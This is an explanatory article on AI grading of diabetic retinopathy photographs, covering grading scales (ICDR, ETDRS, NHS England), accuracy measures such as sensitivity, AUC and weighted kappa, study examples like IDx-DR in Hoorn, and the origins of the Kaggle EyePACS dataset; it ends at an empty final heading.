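# Deep learning for diabetic retinopathy screening: datasets, grading scales and the reliability of AI grading

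## Diabetic eye screening and how a grading system is judged

Diabetic retinopathy (DR) is damage that diabetes does to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It is one of the most common causes of sight loss among working-age adults, and people in its early stages usually notice nothing. Many health services therefore regularly photograph the eyes of people with diabetes, and trained staff check the photographs for early damage. Researchers and companies have trained neural networks to do the same task, and several are now used in clinics.

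In the UK in 2017, 33.8% of people with diabetes aged 12 and over had some diabetic retinopathy, and 12.3% had sight-threatening retinopathy, according to the UK National Screening Committee's evidence review *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026). Grading the photographs takes a lot of work. England screened just over a million people in 2020/21, each visit produces at least four photographs, and up to three people grade them.

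### The lesions and the stages

Long-term high blood sugar weakens the walls of the retina's smallest blood vessels. The first visible sign is usually the microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a vessel wall that appears as a red dot in a photograph. Some microaneurysms leak fluid, which leaves yellowish specks of fat called exudates. Some vessels also bleed. A haemorrhage deep in the retina looks like a dot or blot, while one in the nerve fibres near the surface is flame-shaped. Cotton wool spots, pale patches with soft edges, mark where nerve fibres have lost their blood supply.

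As more vessels close, the veins swell in some places and narrow in others, like a string of beads (venous beading), and small abnormal vessels appear within the retina (intraretinal microvascular abnormalities, or IRMA). Everything up to this point is non-proliferative DR. The proliferative stage begins when the retina, short of oxygen, grows new vessels on the optic disc (where the optic nerve enters the eye) or elsewhere. These vessels are fragile and bleed into the gel that fills the eye, and the scar tissue that follows can pull the retina loose.

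Many of these signs are small and easy to mistake. Under grading definitions that the NHS Diabetic Eye Screening Programme updated in December 2025, graders should view each suspected microaneurysm both in colour and in a "red-free" version of the image to rule out pigment spots, and check overlapping photographs to rule out artefacts. IRMA count only if the grader can see them on the colour image without enlarging it. A cluster of haemorrhages may not come from diabetes, since a blocked retinal vein also produces one.

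Macular oedema is even harder to grade. It is swelling or leakage at the macula, the central part of the retina that serves fine vision. It can accompany retinopathy at different stages, and graders record it separately. A single flat photograph does not show the thickness of the retina, so English graders rely on indirect signs of swelling. Under the programme's *Features-based grading outcomes guidance*, an exudate within one optic-disc diameter of the centre of the macula is enough for referral. A microaneurysm or haemorrhage in the same area is enough only if the person also scores 6/12 or worse on the letter chart (at six metres, they read no better than a normal eye does at twelve). A network that receives only the photograph cannot apply this second rule because it has no letter-chart result.

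Diabetic retinopathy can damage the retina well before it causes symptoms, so screening can find it while there is still time to treat it. Microaneurysms and small haemorrhages usually don't affect sight, and laser treatment or injections into the eye are much better at preventing vision loss than at reversing it. A photograph can also show how advanced the disease is, which matters because the risk rises as lesions accumulate. According to the NHS definitions, the chance of reaching the proliferative stage within a year is 6.2% for one of the milder research grades and 20.7% for moderately severe disease.

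### Taking the photograph

*Diabetic eye screening pathway requirements*, from the NHS Diabetic Eye Screening Programme, describes a visit of about 30 minutes in which staff test the person's sight on a letter chart, put drops in each eye and photograph the retina. The drops widen the pupil (mydriasis) to let in more light. A fundus photograph is a colour photograph of the back of the eye that covers only part of the retina. England takes two per eye, each spanning 45 degrees, one centred on the macula and the other on the optic disc. Scotland photographs a single field and uses drops only when a small pupil spoils the picture.

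The number of photographs and whether the pupils are dilated affect what a grader or a network can find. Photographs miss disease outside the frame, so in England people with the milder kind of pre-proliferative disease go first to a surveillance clinic, where staff take further pictures of the outer retina. If a network is trained on two-field photographs of dilated eyes, the images in a programme that takes one undilated photograph will also differ from its training data.

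A photograph may be too poor to grade because the pupil is small, a cataract clouds the view, or the person blinks. Guidance on image quality from the NHS Diabetic Eye Screening Programme requires, for example, that the centre of the macula lie more than two disc diameters from the edge of the picture and that fine vessels be visible on the surface of the disc. If a set of photographs fails these tests but shows referable disease, the grader still refers the person. If the grader sees no disease, or only mild disease, the set is classed as ungradable, because a poor photograph can show disease but cannot rule it out. The person then returns for new photographs or has an examination at a slit lamp, a microscope for looking into the eye.

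If a test of a computer system excludes ungradable images, it measures accuracy only on the clearer photographs, while a test that counts them as positive will usually report more false alarms. NHS Diabetic eye screening pathway standards from 1st October 2024 treat an unusual rate of ungradable images as a possible sign of trouble with the photography, the equipment or the grading.

### How human graders divide the work

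Graders in England tick the lesions they see on a form instead of choosing a grade directly. Software then applies fixed rules to produce a retinopathy grade from R0 (none) to R3 (proliferative) and a maculopathy grade of M0 or M1, or U for ungradable.

In the flow chart of NHS England's *Diabetic eye screening* guidance, a primary grader looks at every image set. Most sets with no retinopathy need no further grading, and the person returns to routine screening. Sets with background retinopathy (the English name for the mild stage), pre-proliferative disease or maculopathy go to a secondary grader, who does not know the first grade. If the two disagree, an arbitration grader who can see both opinions decides the grade. Suspected proliferative disease and ungradable sets go straight from the primary grader to a referral outcome grader, the clinical lead or a senior colleague, who also reviews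 all other referable disease and decides where the patient should go. People with two negative results in a row return after 24 months, and those with only one return after 12.

To check the first tier, the secondary grader also reads a random 10% of the sets that the primary grader called normal, but no second person sees the other 90%. A false alarm at the first tier therefore takes some of a colleague's time, while a miss usually goes uncorrected until the next appointment. For this reason, Macdonald, Zhelev and colleagues (2025), in *Generating evidence to support the role of AI in diabetic eye screening*, consider high specificity less crucial for software at this step. They also caution that if secondary graders know what the software decided, its false alarms may sway them (anchoring bias), and the accuracy of the whole pathway may then differ from that of the software alone. The UK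 National Screening Committee's *UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence* (2026) considers using software for this first step but does not yet recommend the change.

The programme also tests its human graders. Public Health England's *Diabetic eye screening* guidance defines a full year's participation as 200 test image sets, and each grader receives a sensitivity and a specificity score. Evaluations of computer grading systems also start with these two measures.

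### From a photograph to a score to a decision

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, giving the strength of red, green and blue. Older grading software searched the grid for features that programmers had described by hand, such as microaneurysms. A deep neural network instead passes the numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic, each combining the results of the one before. The final layer gives either a single score for the presence of disease, say between 0 and 1, or one score for each grade. During training, developers show the network photographs that people have already graded, and an algorithm adjusts millions of internal weights, a little at a time, to bring the scores closer to the human grades. Developers don't have to describe a haemorrhage in the software, but the score doesn't come with a list of the lesions behind it, as an English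 grader's form does.

To turn a system's score into a decision, someone has to choose an operating threshold, the score above which the system calls an image positive. The same network makes different errors at different thresholds. Suppose it scores five eyes, giving 0.9 and 0.4 to the two diseased eyes and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 to the three healthy ones. With the threshold at 0.3, the system catches both diseased eyes and wrongly flags one healthy eye. With the threshold at 0.7, it flags no healthy eyes but misses one diseased eye.

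### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases the system flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases it does not flag. At a threshold of 0.3, the five eyes give a sensitivity of 100% (2/2) and a specificity of 67% (2/3). At 0.7, the figures are 50% and 100%. Studies define "diseased" differently, for example as any DR or only as DR severe enough for referral, so two sensitivities are comparable only if both studies used the same definition.

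The receiver operating characteristic curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate (one minus specificity) at every possible threshold. The area under it, the AUC, is the chance that a random diseased case scores higher than a random healthy one. The five eyes make six such pairs. The diseased eye at 0.9 scores higher than all three healthy eyes and the one at 0.4 scores higher than two of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUC averages over all thresholds, it does not measure performance at the one threshold a clinic will use, and Macdonald and colleagues argue that the accuracy at that point should inform the decision to adopt a system.

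### Predictive value and prevalence

A patient with a positive result wants to know how likely it is to be right. The positive predictive value measures this as the share of flagged cases that have the disease. The negative predictive value is the share of passed cases that do not have the disease. Both depend on prevalence, the proportion of people screened who have the disease. The table shows results for 1,000 people screened by a system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

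| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased, flagged | 90 | 18 |
| Diseased, missed | 10 | 2 |
| Healthy, flagged | 90 | 98 |
| Healthy, passed | 810 | 882 |
| Positive predictive value | 90/180 = 50% | 18/116 ≈ 16% |
| Negative predictive value | 810/820 ≈ 98.8% | 882/884 ≈ 99.8% |

At 10% prevalence, half of positive results are correct. At 2%, the same system's positive results are correct about one time in six, because people without the disease outnumber those with it by 49 to 1 and a tenth of them still test positive. The choice of target condition also changes the prevalence, and so the share of positive results that are correct. With the British figures above and the same 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, about 82% of positive results would be correct for any DR and about 56% for sight-threatening disease.

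Changing the prevalence does not by itself alter sensitivity or specificity. In practice, though, both can differ between hospitals and routine screening, because hospital patients tend to have more advanced disease, which is easier to see.

### Agreement across several grades: quadratic weighted kappa

Sensitivity and specificity need a yes or a no. When a system assigns one of several ordered grades, researchers often report quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which corrects for agreement by chance and penalises large errors more than small ones. For N grades,

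κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (N − 1)².

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of images to which the reference gives grade i and the system gives grade j. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance, which is the total of row i times the total of column j, divided by the number of images. The weight is 0 for agreement and 1 for the largest possible error. Below are 100 images on a three-grade scale, with the numbers expected by chance in brackets.

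| Reference grade | System: 0 | System: 1 | System: 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 (36) | 6 (12) | 2 (12) | 60 |
| 1 | 6 (12) | 10 (4) | 4 (4) | 20 |
| 2 | 2 (12) | 4 (4) | 14 (4) | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 20 | 20 | 100 |

A one-grade error weighs 1/4 and a two-grade error weighs 1. The weighted sum of observed errors is 20 × 1/4 + 4 × 1 = 9, the sum expected by chance is 32 × 1/4 + 24 × 1 = 32, and κ = 1 − 9/32 ≈ 0.72. The system agrees with the reference on 76 images. If the other 24 were all one grade out, with the same totals for each grade, κ would rise to 0.81, and if all were two grades out it would fall to 0.25. A system that gave every image grade 0 would be right on 60 of the 100 images but have a κ of 0, which is useful because most photographs in this field are normal.

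QWK gives the same weight to errors in either direction, so grading a healthy eye as severely diseased counts as much as grading a severely diseased eye as healthy. On a five-grade scale, every one-grade error has a weight of 1/16, whether or not it changes the decision to refer the patient to a specialist. A system can therefore have a high QWK but poor sensitivity for referral.

### Whose grades, and whose photographs

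All of these measures compare the system with a reference standard, the grades that a study treats as correct. These may come from one grader, from a majority vote, or from adjudication, in which specialists discuss disagreements until they agree on a grade. They may also come from a screening programme's routine records. Under the tiered English rules, most normal grades come from a single reader, so if software correctly flags an eye that this reader passed, the result counts as a false alarm.

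The source of the test photographs is just as important. Developers commonly set aside part of their own dataset for testing, which is called internal validation. According to the UK National Screening Committee's review, this can substantially overestimate performance. External validation uses photographs from sites that supplied no training data. Most studies of either kind are retrospective, meaning they run the system on stored images. Prospective studies collect new images, and in some of them the system's result also determines what happens to the patient.

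Systems often perform worse on external tests because of domain shift, a difference between training and test data in camera, population, protocol or labelling. Domain shift can make a system miss more disease even when its AUC stays the same. Suppose a new camera halves every score in the five-eye example, so that the diseased eyes get 0.45 and 0.2 and the healthy ones 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05. The ranking is unchanged, so the AUC is still 5/6. But a clinic that keeps its threshold at 0.3 now catches one of the two diseased eyes instead of both.

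## The international severity scale and the referral decision

Many studies of computer grading use the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy (ICDR) severity scale to decide which eyes count as diseased. The scale has five grades, from 0 (no retinopathy) to 4 (proliferative retinopathy). Researchers and screening programmes differ on the grade at which a patient should see a specialist, so a photograph that counts as a missed case in one study can count as a correct negative in another.

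### Why ophthalmologists wanted a simpler scale

In 1968, experts met at Airlie House in Virginia and drew up a standard classification of diabetic retinopathy. Researchers later adapted it for the Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study (ETDRS), a large American trial of laser treatment, and that version became the research standard. *Classification of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* (Wu, Fernandez-Loaiza and colleagues, 2013) describes how a grader compares stereoscopic photographs of seven areas of the retina with a set of standard photographs and assigns one of 13 levels. The levels run from 10 (no retinopathy) to 85 (severe bleeding into the gel of the eye, or a retinal detachment that reaches the macula).

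Few doctors used the ETDRS levels outside trials. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Summary* (2002) of the new international scale, the ETDRS scale had too many levels, and its rules and comparisons with standard photographs were hard to remember. The Academy wanted a vocabulary that retina specialists, general ophthalmologists, diabetes specialists and family doctors could share, since they may all look after the same patient.

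Wilkinson, Ferris and colleagues (2003) published the scales in *Proposed international clinical diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema disease severity scales*. Their group of 31 members from 16 countries commented on a draft by email, developed the scales at a workshop in April 2002, and then rated how far they agreed with each part (a modified Delphi method). All of them wanted a separate grade for eyes with no retinopathy, and the group opposed combining it with minimal retinopathy.

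The international severity scale ties its grades to the risk of the disease getting worse. Its designers did not intend it to replace the ETDRS levels in research, and they expected health services in different countries to apply it in different ways. They had in mind a doctor looking directly into a dilated eye, but studies of computer grading apply the same definitions to one or two photographs per eye, which show less of the retina.

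### The five grades and the 4-2-1 rule

| ICDR grade | Name | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No apparent retinopathy | No abnormalities |
| 1 | Mild non-proliferative DR | Microaneurysms only |
| 2 | Moderate non-proliferative DR | More than microaneurysms, but less than grade 3 |
| 3 | Severe non-proliferative DR | Any one feature of the 4-2-1 rule, and no sign of proliferative disease |
| 4 | Proliferative DR | New vessels, or bleeding into the gel of the eye or in front of the retina |

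The 4-2-1 rule divides the retina into four quadrants, and its name gives the number of quadrants that each lesion must affect. An eye has severe non-proliferative DR if it has any one of these:

- more than 20 haemorrhages in each of the 4 quadrants
- definite venous beading in at least 2 quadrants
- prominent IRMA (small abnormal vessels within the retina) in at least 1 quadrant

An eye with 30, 28, 25 and 15 haemorrhages in its four quadrants, 98 in all, and no beading or IRMA is grade 2 because one quadrant has too few. An eye with 21 in every quadrant has only 84 but is grade 3. The first eye would also be grade 3 if it had prominent IRMA in a single quadrant. The NHS Diabetic Eye Screening Programme's *Grading definitions for referable disease* suggest counting the quadrant with the fewest haemorrhages first, since that count can show whether all four quadrants have enough.

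The international scale requires haemorrhages in more quadrants than venous beading or intraretinal microvascular abnormalities (IRMA) for a grade of severe non-proliferative retinopathy. This fits evidence that the American Academy of Ophthalmology cites from the ETDRS and a long-running study in Wisconsin, in which IRMA and venous beading best predicted progression to proliferative disease.

Severe disease has its own grade because people with type 2 diabetes who reach it benefit from early treatment. Wu and colleagues estimate that an eye at this grade has a 50% chance of developing high-risk proliferative disease without laser treatment, and they consider this the key grade to identify.

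Grade 2 covers everything between grades 1 and 3, so it includes an eye with one microaneurysm and one haemorrhage, and can include an eye with 98 haemorrhages.

### Macular oedema has its own scale

Wilkinson and colleagues classified macular oedema separately, as apparently absent or apparently present. If it is present, an examiner with suitable training and equipment can subdivide it by how close the thickening or exudates are to the centre of the macula. They are far from the centre in mild oedema, approach it in moderate oedema and involve it in severe oedema.

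Graders have to infer retinal thickening from exudates on a flat photograph, but the American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Diabetic Retinopathy* guideline treats exudates as a sign of current or previous oedema, so the swelling may already have gone. In *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a 2026 study from Liberia, researchers graded oedema from single photographs and acknowledged that they could assess only what the photographs showed.

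Other studies use an older ETDRS category, clinically significant macular oedema. This requires thickening within 500 micrometres of the centre of the macula, exudates within that distance with thickening beside them, or a thickened area at least as large as the optic disc that lies partly within one disc diameter of the centre. Some oedema graded mild on the international scale would meet none of these criteria. English graders use different referral criteria, which include an exudate close to the centre and any group of exudates within the macula that covers at least half the area of the optic disc.

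### ETDRS levels, English grades and the risk of progression

The table below aligns the scales. Its percentages, taken from the NHS definitions, are the chance of reaching proliferative disease within a year. The ETDRS researchers calculated them on an interim version of their scale, whose levels 30, 41 and 45 correspond to the final levels 35, 43 and 47.

| ICDR grade | ETDRS level | Typical findings | Risk within a year | English grade |
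|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, 14, 15 | None, or questionable | not given | R0 |
| 1 | 20 | Microaneurysms only | not given | R1 |
| 2 | 35 | Some haemorrhages or exudates | 6.2% | R1 |
| 2 | 43 | More widespread haemorrhages, or definite IRMA in a few fields | 11.3% | R2 |
| 2 | 47 | Both of the level 43 findings, or definite venous beading in one field | 20.7% | R2 |
| 3 | 53 | The 4-2-1 rule | see below | R2 |
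| 4 | 61 and above | New vessels or their complications | already proliferative | R3 |

The 50% figure for severe disease measures progression to a later and more dangerous stage, so it is not comparable with the other figures. But within grade 2 alone, the one-year risk more than triples from level 35 to level 47.

Grade names are also inconsistent across scales. Level 35 is "mild" non-proliferative disease in ETDRS terms but "moderate" in ICDR terms, so two researchers who both write "mild" may mean different severities. Scotland and England both label their grades with the letter R, but Scotland's R3 is a non-proliferative grade that roughly matches ETDRS 47, while England's R3 is proliferative disease.

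England has recently moved closer to the international scale. In the 2021 edition of its definitions, the NHS Diabetic Eye Screening Programme treated R2 as a single grade and told graders to refer people with any of its main features. The current edition divides R2 into higher-risk R2H and lower-risk R2L. R2H follows the 4-2-1 rule and leads to a routine hospital referral. R2L starts at eight or more blot haemorrhages, venous beading in one quadrant, or any IRMA milder than an ETDRS standard photograph, and leads to a surveillance clinic.

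R2H is therefore close to ICDR grade 3 but not identical, because English graders count microaneurysms together with haemorrhages towards the total of 20 per quadrant. England also splits R3 into active disease (R3A), which needs an urgent referral, and stable disease after treatment (R3S), which has no ICDR grade.

### How studies merge the grades

Most tests of computer grading reduce the grades to a yes or a no. The table lists the usual ways to do this, and its last column applies each to an eye at ETDRS level 35 with no macular disease.

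| Target condition | Retinopathy that counts | Does macular oedema also count? | Lowest ETDRS level that counts | Eye at ETDRS 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any DR | ICDR 1–4 | No | 20 | Positive |
| More-than-mild DR | ICDR 2–4 | Varies | 35 | Positive |
| Referable DR, retinopathy only | ICDR 2–4 | No | 35 | Positive |
| Referable DR, with macular oedema | ICDR 2–4 | Yes | 35 | Positive |
| Vision-threatening DR | ICDR 3–4 | Yes | 53 | Negative |
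| Referable disease in England | R2 or R3 | Yes (M1) | 43 | Negative |

In practice, "referable DR" often means more-than-mild DR, but the definition varies between studies. Zhelev, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Test accuracy of artificial intelligence-based grading of fundus images in diabetic retinopathy*, reviewed 43 studies and listed the definition each one used. The most common was moderate or worse non-proliferative DR, or macular oedema. Some studies left out macular oedema, and some added ungradable images. One Spanish study counted any DR, while two Portuguese studies counted non-proliferative disease only if the macula was also affected. The share of people with referable disease ranged from 1% to 47%, partly because the definitions differed and partly because the patients did.

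The choice of target also changes how a system compares with a doctor. *Validation of a deep learning system for the detection of diabetic retinopathy*, a study of Indigenous Australians, compared a network with one retina specialist, using the decisions of a three-person panel as the reference standard. The network's sensitivity was 98.0% for more-than-mild DR and 96.2% for vision-threatening DR, while the specialist's was 87.1% and 84.4%. For all-cause referable DR, a broader category, the network's sensitivity was 93.7% and the specialist's was 74.4%, a gap of about 19 points compared with about 11 for more-than-mild DR. The network's specificity was lower than the specialist's on all three targets.

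On the full five-grade scale, the network and the specialist performed almost equally well, with QWKs of 0.88 and 0.89. A reader could not tell from these scores alone that the specialist had missed about one in eight of the eyes with more-than-mild disease.

### One photograph under two sets of rules

For example, a photograph might show six microaneurysms and three small haemorrhages, all well away from the centre of the macula, but no exudates, venous beading, IRMA or new vessels. The eye would be at ETDRS level 35, with no macular disease.

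Under the ICDR scale, the eye's microaneurysms rule out grade 0 and its haemorrhages rule out grade 1. It meets none of the 4-2-1 criteria and has no new vessels, so it is grade 2, moderate non-proliferative DR. A study that sets its referral threshold at grade 2 counts this eye as referable.

Suppose a grader in the English screening programme records microaneurysms and haemorrhages. There are fewer than eight blot haemorrhages and no other signs of R2, so the retinopathy grade is R1. No signs near the centre of the macula require referral, so the maculopathy grade is M0. With a grade of R1M0, the person returns for screening in a year.

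Neither result is a grading mistake. The person has roughly a 1 in 16 chance of developing proliferative disease before the next annual visit, and England accepts that risk at this step. The NHS definitions also include the more cautious ETDRS schedule, under which a clinic sees such a patient again after four to six months. A health service that cannot rely on people to come back might reasonably refer them at once.

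The choice of referral line can greatly change the measured accuracy of software. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 80 are at ETDRS 35, 30 have more advanced disease and none has macular oedema. A network that applied the ICDR line perfectly would flag all 110. Judged by the English line, it would have 80 false alarms among the 970 people without referable disease, giving a specificity of 92% and a positive predictive value of 27%. A network that applied the English line perfectly would flag 30 people. Judged by the ICDR line, its sensitivity would be 30 out of 110, or 27%.

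Differences in what counts as referable disease may have affected the results for EyeArt, a commercial system that appears several times in the review by Zhelev and colleagues. Its specificity was 91.1% on 107,001 visits in the United States, where the target was moderate disease or worse, and 54.0% on 30,405 visits in England, where the target was R2, R3, M1 or an ungradable result. The cameras, the patients and possibly the operating threshold also differed, so the difference in target probably explains only part of the gap.

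### Which grading errors survive the merging

The table below shows how each possible grading error affects the referral decision when a study sets the referral threshold at ICDR grade 2 and ignores macular oedema. "Hidden" means that the two grades differ but the referral decision is the same.

| Reference grade | System: 0 | System: 1 | System: 2 | System: 3 | System: 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
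| 0 | correct | hidden | false referral | false referral | false referral |
| 1 | hidden | correct | false referral | false referral | false referral |
| 2 | missed referral | missed referral | correct | hidden | hidden |
| 3 | missed referral | missed referral | hidden | correct | hidden |
| 4 | missed referral | missed referral | hidden | hidden | correct |

A system can confuse the five grades of the international scale in 20 ways. If patients are referred from grade 2 upwards, 8 of these errors leave the referral decision unchanged, 6 cause missed referrals and 6 cause false referrals. Errors of a single grade change the decision only when they confuse grades 1 and 2. Sensitivity for referable DR therefore depends heavily on whether a system can distinguish an eye with only a few microaneurysms from one that also has a haemorrhage.

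Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) penalizes grading a proliferative eye as moderate four times as heavily as grading a moderate eye as mild, although only the second error prevents a referral to a specialist. The first error can still matter to patients because, in England, active proliferative disease calls for an urgent appointment, and a patient whose disease is graded as moderate may wait longer than is safe.

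If a study targets vision-threatening DR instead, the referral threshold rises to grade 3. Confusing grades 1 and 2 then no longer affects the decision, but confusing grades 2 and 3 does. No ICDR cutoff matches the English threshold, which falls within grade 2, so a grade of 2 alone is not enough to tell whether an eye would be referred in England.

### The Hoorn study: one system, two sensitivities

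The Hoorn Diabetes Care System gives annual check-ups to almost everyone with type 2 diabetes in the West-Friesland area of the Netherlands. In 2018 van der Heijden and colleagues published a test of IDx-DR, a commercial grading system, on retinal photographs from 898 of these patients. Three retina specialists graded the photographs independently and resolved disagreements by consensus. The researchers then evaluated IDx-DR twice, once with the ICDR scale and once with the scale of EURODIAB, a European study of the complications of diabetes.

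Zhelev and colleagues reported that sensitivity for referable DR was 91% under the EURODIAB criteria and 68% under ICDR. Specificity was similar, at 84% and 86%. The confidence intervals for sensitivity were wide, 69% to 98% for EURODIAB and 56% to 79% for ICDR, because few of the patients had referable disease.

The counts in this table are estimated from the published percentages. Zhelev and colleagues give a prevalence of 2.4%, or about 22 people, which fits the EURODIAB interval. The narrower ICDR interval implies about 63 people.

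| | EURODIAB criteria | ICDR criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Referable, flagged | 20 | 43 |
| Referable, missed | 2 | 20 |
| Not referable, flagged | 140 | 117 |
| Not referable, passed | 736 | 718 |
| Total flagged | 160 | 160 |
| Total passed | 738 | 738 |

The totals match, as they should if the system gave each patient the same result in both analyses. Switching from EURODIAB to ICDR reclassified about 41 people as having referable disease. The system had flagged about 23 of them, who changed from false alarms to correct referrals. It had passed the other 18, who became missed cases and lowered the sensitivity.

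The likely reason is that both scales have a "moderate" grade but begin it at different points. *Prediction models for development of retinopathy in people with type 2 diabetes* (van der Heijden, Nijpels and colleagues, 2020) used the EURODIAB scale for a larger group from the same care system. That scale runs from 0 to 5. Grade 1 is "minimal" non-proliferative retinopathy, and in this study grade 2 (moderate) and above counted as referable. On the ICDR scale, a single haemorrhage beside a microaneurysm is already moderate. The 41 people probably had a few small lesions, enough for ICDR grade 2 but only minimal retinopathy on the EURODIAB scale.

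Populations like this one have many eyes close to the referral threshold. In the larger group, 493 of the 10,715 people without referable disease had mild retinopathy at the start, and only 237 people developed referable disease within five years. When mild disease is much more common than advanced disease, lowering the threshold slightly can more than double the number of referable cases.

Which figure is more relevant depends on the clinic's referral policy. A system that misses about a third of patients at ICDR grade 2 is inadequate for a clinic that wants to refer all of them. If the clinic instead sees people with a few haemorrhages again in a year, as England does, most of the extra missed cases would have had a routine recall anyway.

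The more worrying errors involve advanced disease. Zhelev and colleagues report one missed case of vision-threatening DR under either scale, but *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a later review, gives a sensitivity of only about 62% to 64% for vision-threatening DR in the same study. Both can be right if the system flagged the remaining eyes as referable but did not classify them as vision-threatening. Those patients would then still have reached a specialist.

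Sensitivity also varies between studies that use the same scale. Under ICDR criteria, IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 79.4% in another Dutch primary care study and 96.8% on a French set of photographs, both of which Zhelev and colleagues include. The mix of borderline and obvious disease may have differed between those groups.

### Are five grades enough?

The main argument for the ICDR scale is that doctors can remember it. Wu and colleagues recommend it for that reason, and because an examiner can apply it without a retinal scan or dye injection. The scale also groups eyes by what should happen next. NHS Scotland's *Ophthalmic Classification* describes severity grading as a way to predict who will develop proliferative disease, and therefore how long a patient can safely wait. It quotes intervals from the American Academy of Ophthalmology of 12 months for mild disease, 6 for moderate and 3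 to 4 for severe.

Fewer grades leave fewer boundaries to disagree about, which should also make grading more reproducible if the remaining boundaries are easy to judge. The boundary between grades 1 and 2 is hard to judge because microaneurysms and small haemorrhages both look like red dots. English graders can ignore the difference at this stage because either lesion gives R1, but they have to count blot haemorrhages to apply a threshold of eight. The 2021 definitions acknowledged that blots are difficult to count, and reported that most experts found between 8 and 10 in the pair of photographs illustrating the threshold.

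The strongest objection to the scale is that grade 2 is too broad. An eye can go from a 6.2% to a 20.7% yearly risk of proliferative disease without changing grade, so a doctor who compares only the ICDR grades from two visits would see no progression. A network trained on these grades has the same limitation, because its labels do not distinguish an eye with three haemorrhages from one with 98. The ETDRS levels do, which is one reason researchers still use them in trials.

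Grades 3 and 4 also cover a wide range of severity. The American Academy of Ophthalmology uses an extra category, very severe non-proliferative DR, for eyes that meet two or more parts of the 4-2-1 rule, and divides proliferative disease into high-risk and non-high-risk. According to NHS Scotland, very severe disease shortens the interval between examinations to two or three months.

Another objection is that the 4-2-1 rule counts haemorrhages by quadrant, but the count depends on how much of each quadrant the examiner can see. Two 45-degree photographs leave out most of the outer retina, or periphery, so an eye with 20 haemorrhages in a quadrant may show only 12 of them. Ultra-widefield cameras capture far more. *Comparison of early diabetic retinopathy staging in asymptomatic patients*, a pilot study that also tested IDx-DR, gave each widefield image two ICDR grades, one for the area that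 the seven ETDRS photographs would cover and one for everything visible out to the far periphery. If the two grades differ, the eye's ICDR grade depends on which area is used.

National programmes and professional bodies have so far dealt with these problems by adding to the scale or dividing its grades, and the five grades of 2003 remain in use, as in the Liberian study of 2026. England's split of R2 partly addresses both objections. It separates higher-risk eyes from lower-risk ones, and people graded R2L have extra photographs taken of the retinal periphery before the programme decides whether to refer them to hospital.

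To add such distinctions to an existing dataset, someone has to look at the grade 2 photographs again, because the grade does not record which lesions the grader saw.

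## EyePACS: the 2015 competition dataset

Many studies of computer grading use photographs from a contest that Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, ran from February to July 2015. Entrants wrote software to assign one of the five ICDR grades to a fundus photograph. The release contains 88,702 photographs, one of each eye of 44,351 people. Each photograph has a single grade, with no record of the lesions that the grade was based on.

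### Where the photographs came from

EyePACS, which supplied the photographs, is an American telescreening network. Staff at primary care clinics photograph the eyes of people with diabetes and upload the pictures, and certified readers elsewhere grade the retinopathy and advise on referral. The California Healthcare Foundation sponsored the competition.

*The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System*, the American evaluation of EyeArt on 107,001 visits, gives an idea of how EyePACS worked at about that time. The visits took place at 404 clinics between January 2014 and September 2015. Staff photographed three overlapping areas of each retina and widened the pupils in about 46% of visits. The competition release has only one photograph per eye, so a model trained on it gets one of the three views that an EyePACS reader would normally have.

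Voets, Møllersen and Bongo (2019) point out in *Reproduction study using public data* that Kaggle published little about the origin of its selection. According to Kaggle's description of the data, reproduced in Academic Torrents' *Kaggle Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Training Dataset (DRD)* (2019), the photographs came from several models and types of camera. Some show the retina as it lies in the eye, and others show it upside down and reversed, as a doctor sees it through a hand-held lens. Entrants could tell the two apart by a notch on the edge of the picture, which only the upright ones have, or by whether the macula was slightly above or below the level of the optic nerve.

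Kaggle released 35,126 photographs with grades for training and kept back the grades of the other 53,576 for testing. During the contest, a public leaderboard showed scores on about 20% of the test photographs, and the remaining 80% decided the final ranking. TensorFlow's *diabetic retinopathy detection*, a ready-made version of the dataset for programmers, splits the 53,576 test photographs into a "validation" part of 10,906 and a "test" part of 42,670. A score reported on "the EyePACS test set" may therefore be based on either 53,576 photographs or 42,670.

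### Other collections called EyePACS

The name EyePACS causes confusion because EyePACS supplied photographs for both the 2015 Kaggle competition and a 2016 study in which Google researchers trained a network to detect referable DR. Voets and colleagues tried to reproduce that study with the Kaggle photographs and describe how the two collections differ.

| Collection | Photographs | Source | Grades | Public? |
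|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle release | 88,702 | EyePACS | One per photograph | Yes |
| Google's training and tuning images | 118,419 | EyePACS and three eye hospitals in India | Ophthalmologists regraded them, several per photograph | No |
| EyePACS-1, a Google test set | 9,963 | EyePACS sites, May to October 2015 | Ophthalmologists regraded them, several per photograph | No |

The EyePACS-1 photographs were taken after the Kaggle contest opened. Google's researchers have also used other EyePACS images, for example in *Predicting Risk of Developing Diabetic Retinopathy using Deep Learning* (2020), where EyePACS-certified graders recorded individual lesions under a modified ETDRS protocol.

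Researchers still confuse these collections. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *M-IDoL*, credit the 88,702 Kaggle photographs to the Google study. *Diabetic Retinopathy Grading by Deep Graph Correlation Network on Retinal Images* describes a dataset drawn partly from the three Indian hospitals, as Google's was, but then repeats Kaggle's remarks about inverted pictures. Either account could lead readers to conclude wrongly that several ophthalmologists graded each Kaggle photograph, or that Google's AUC of 0.99 on EyePACS-1 was measured on the Kaggle data.

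### One grade per photograph

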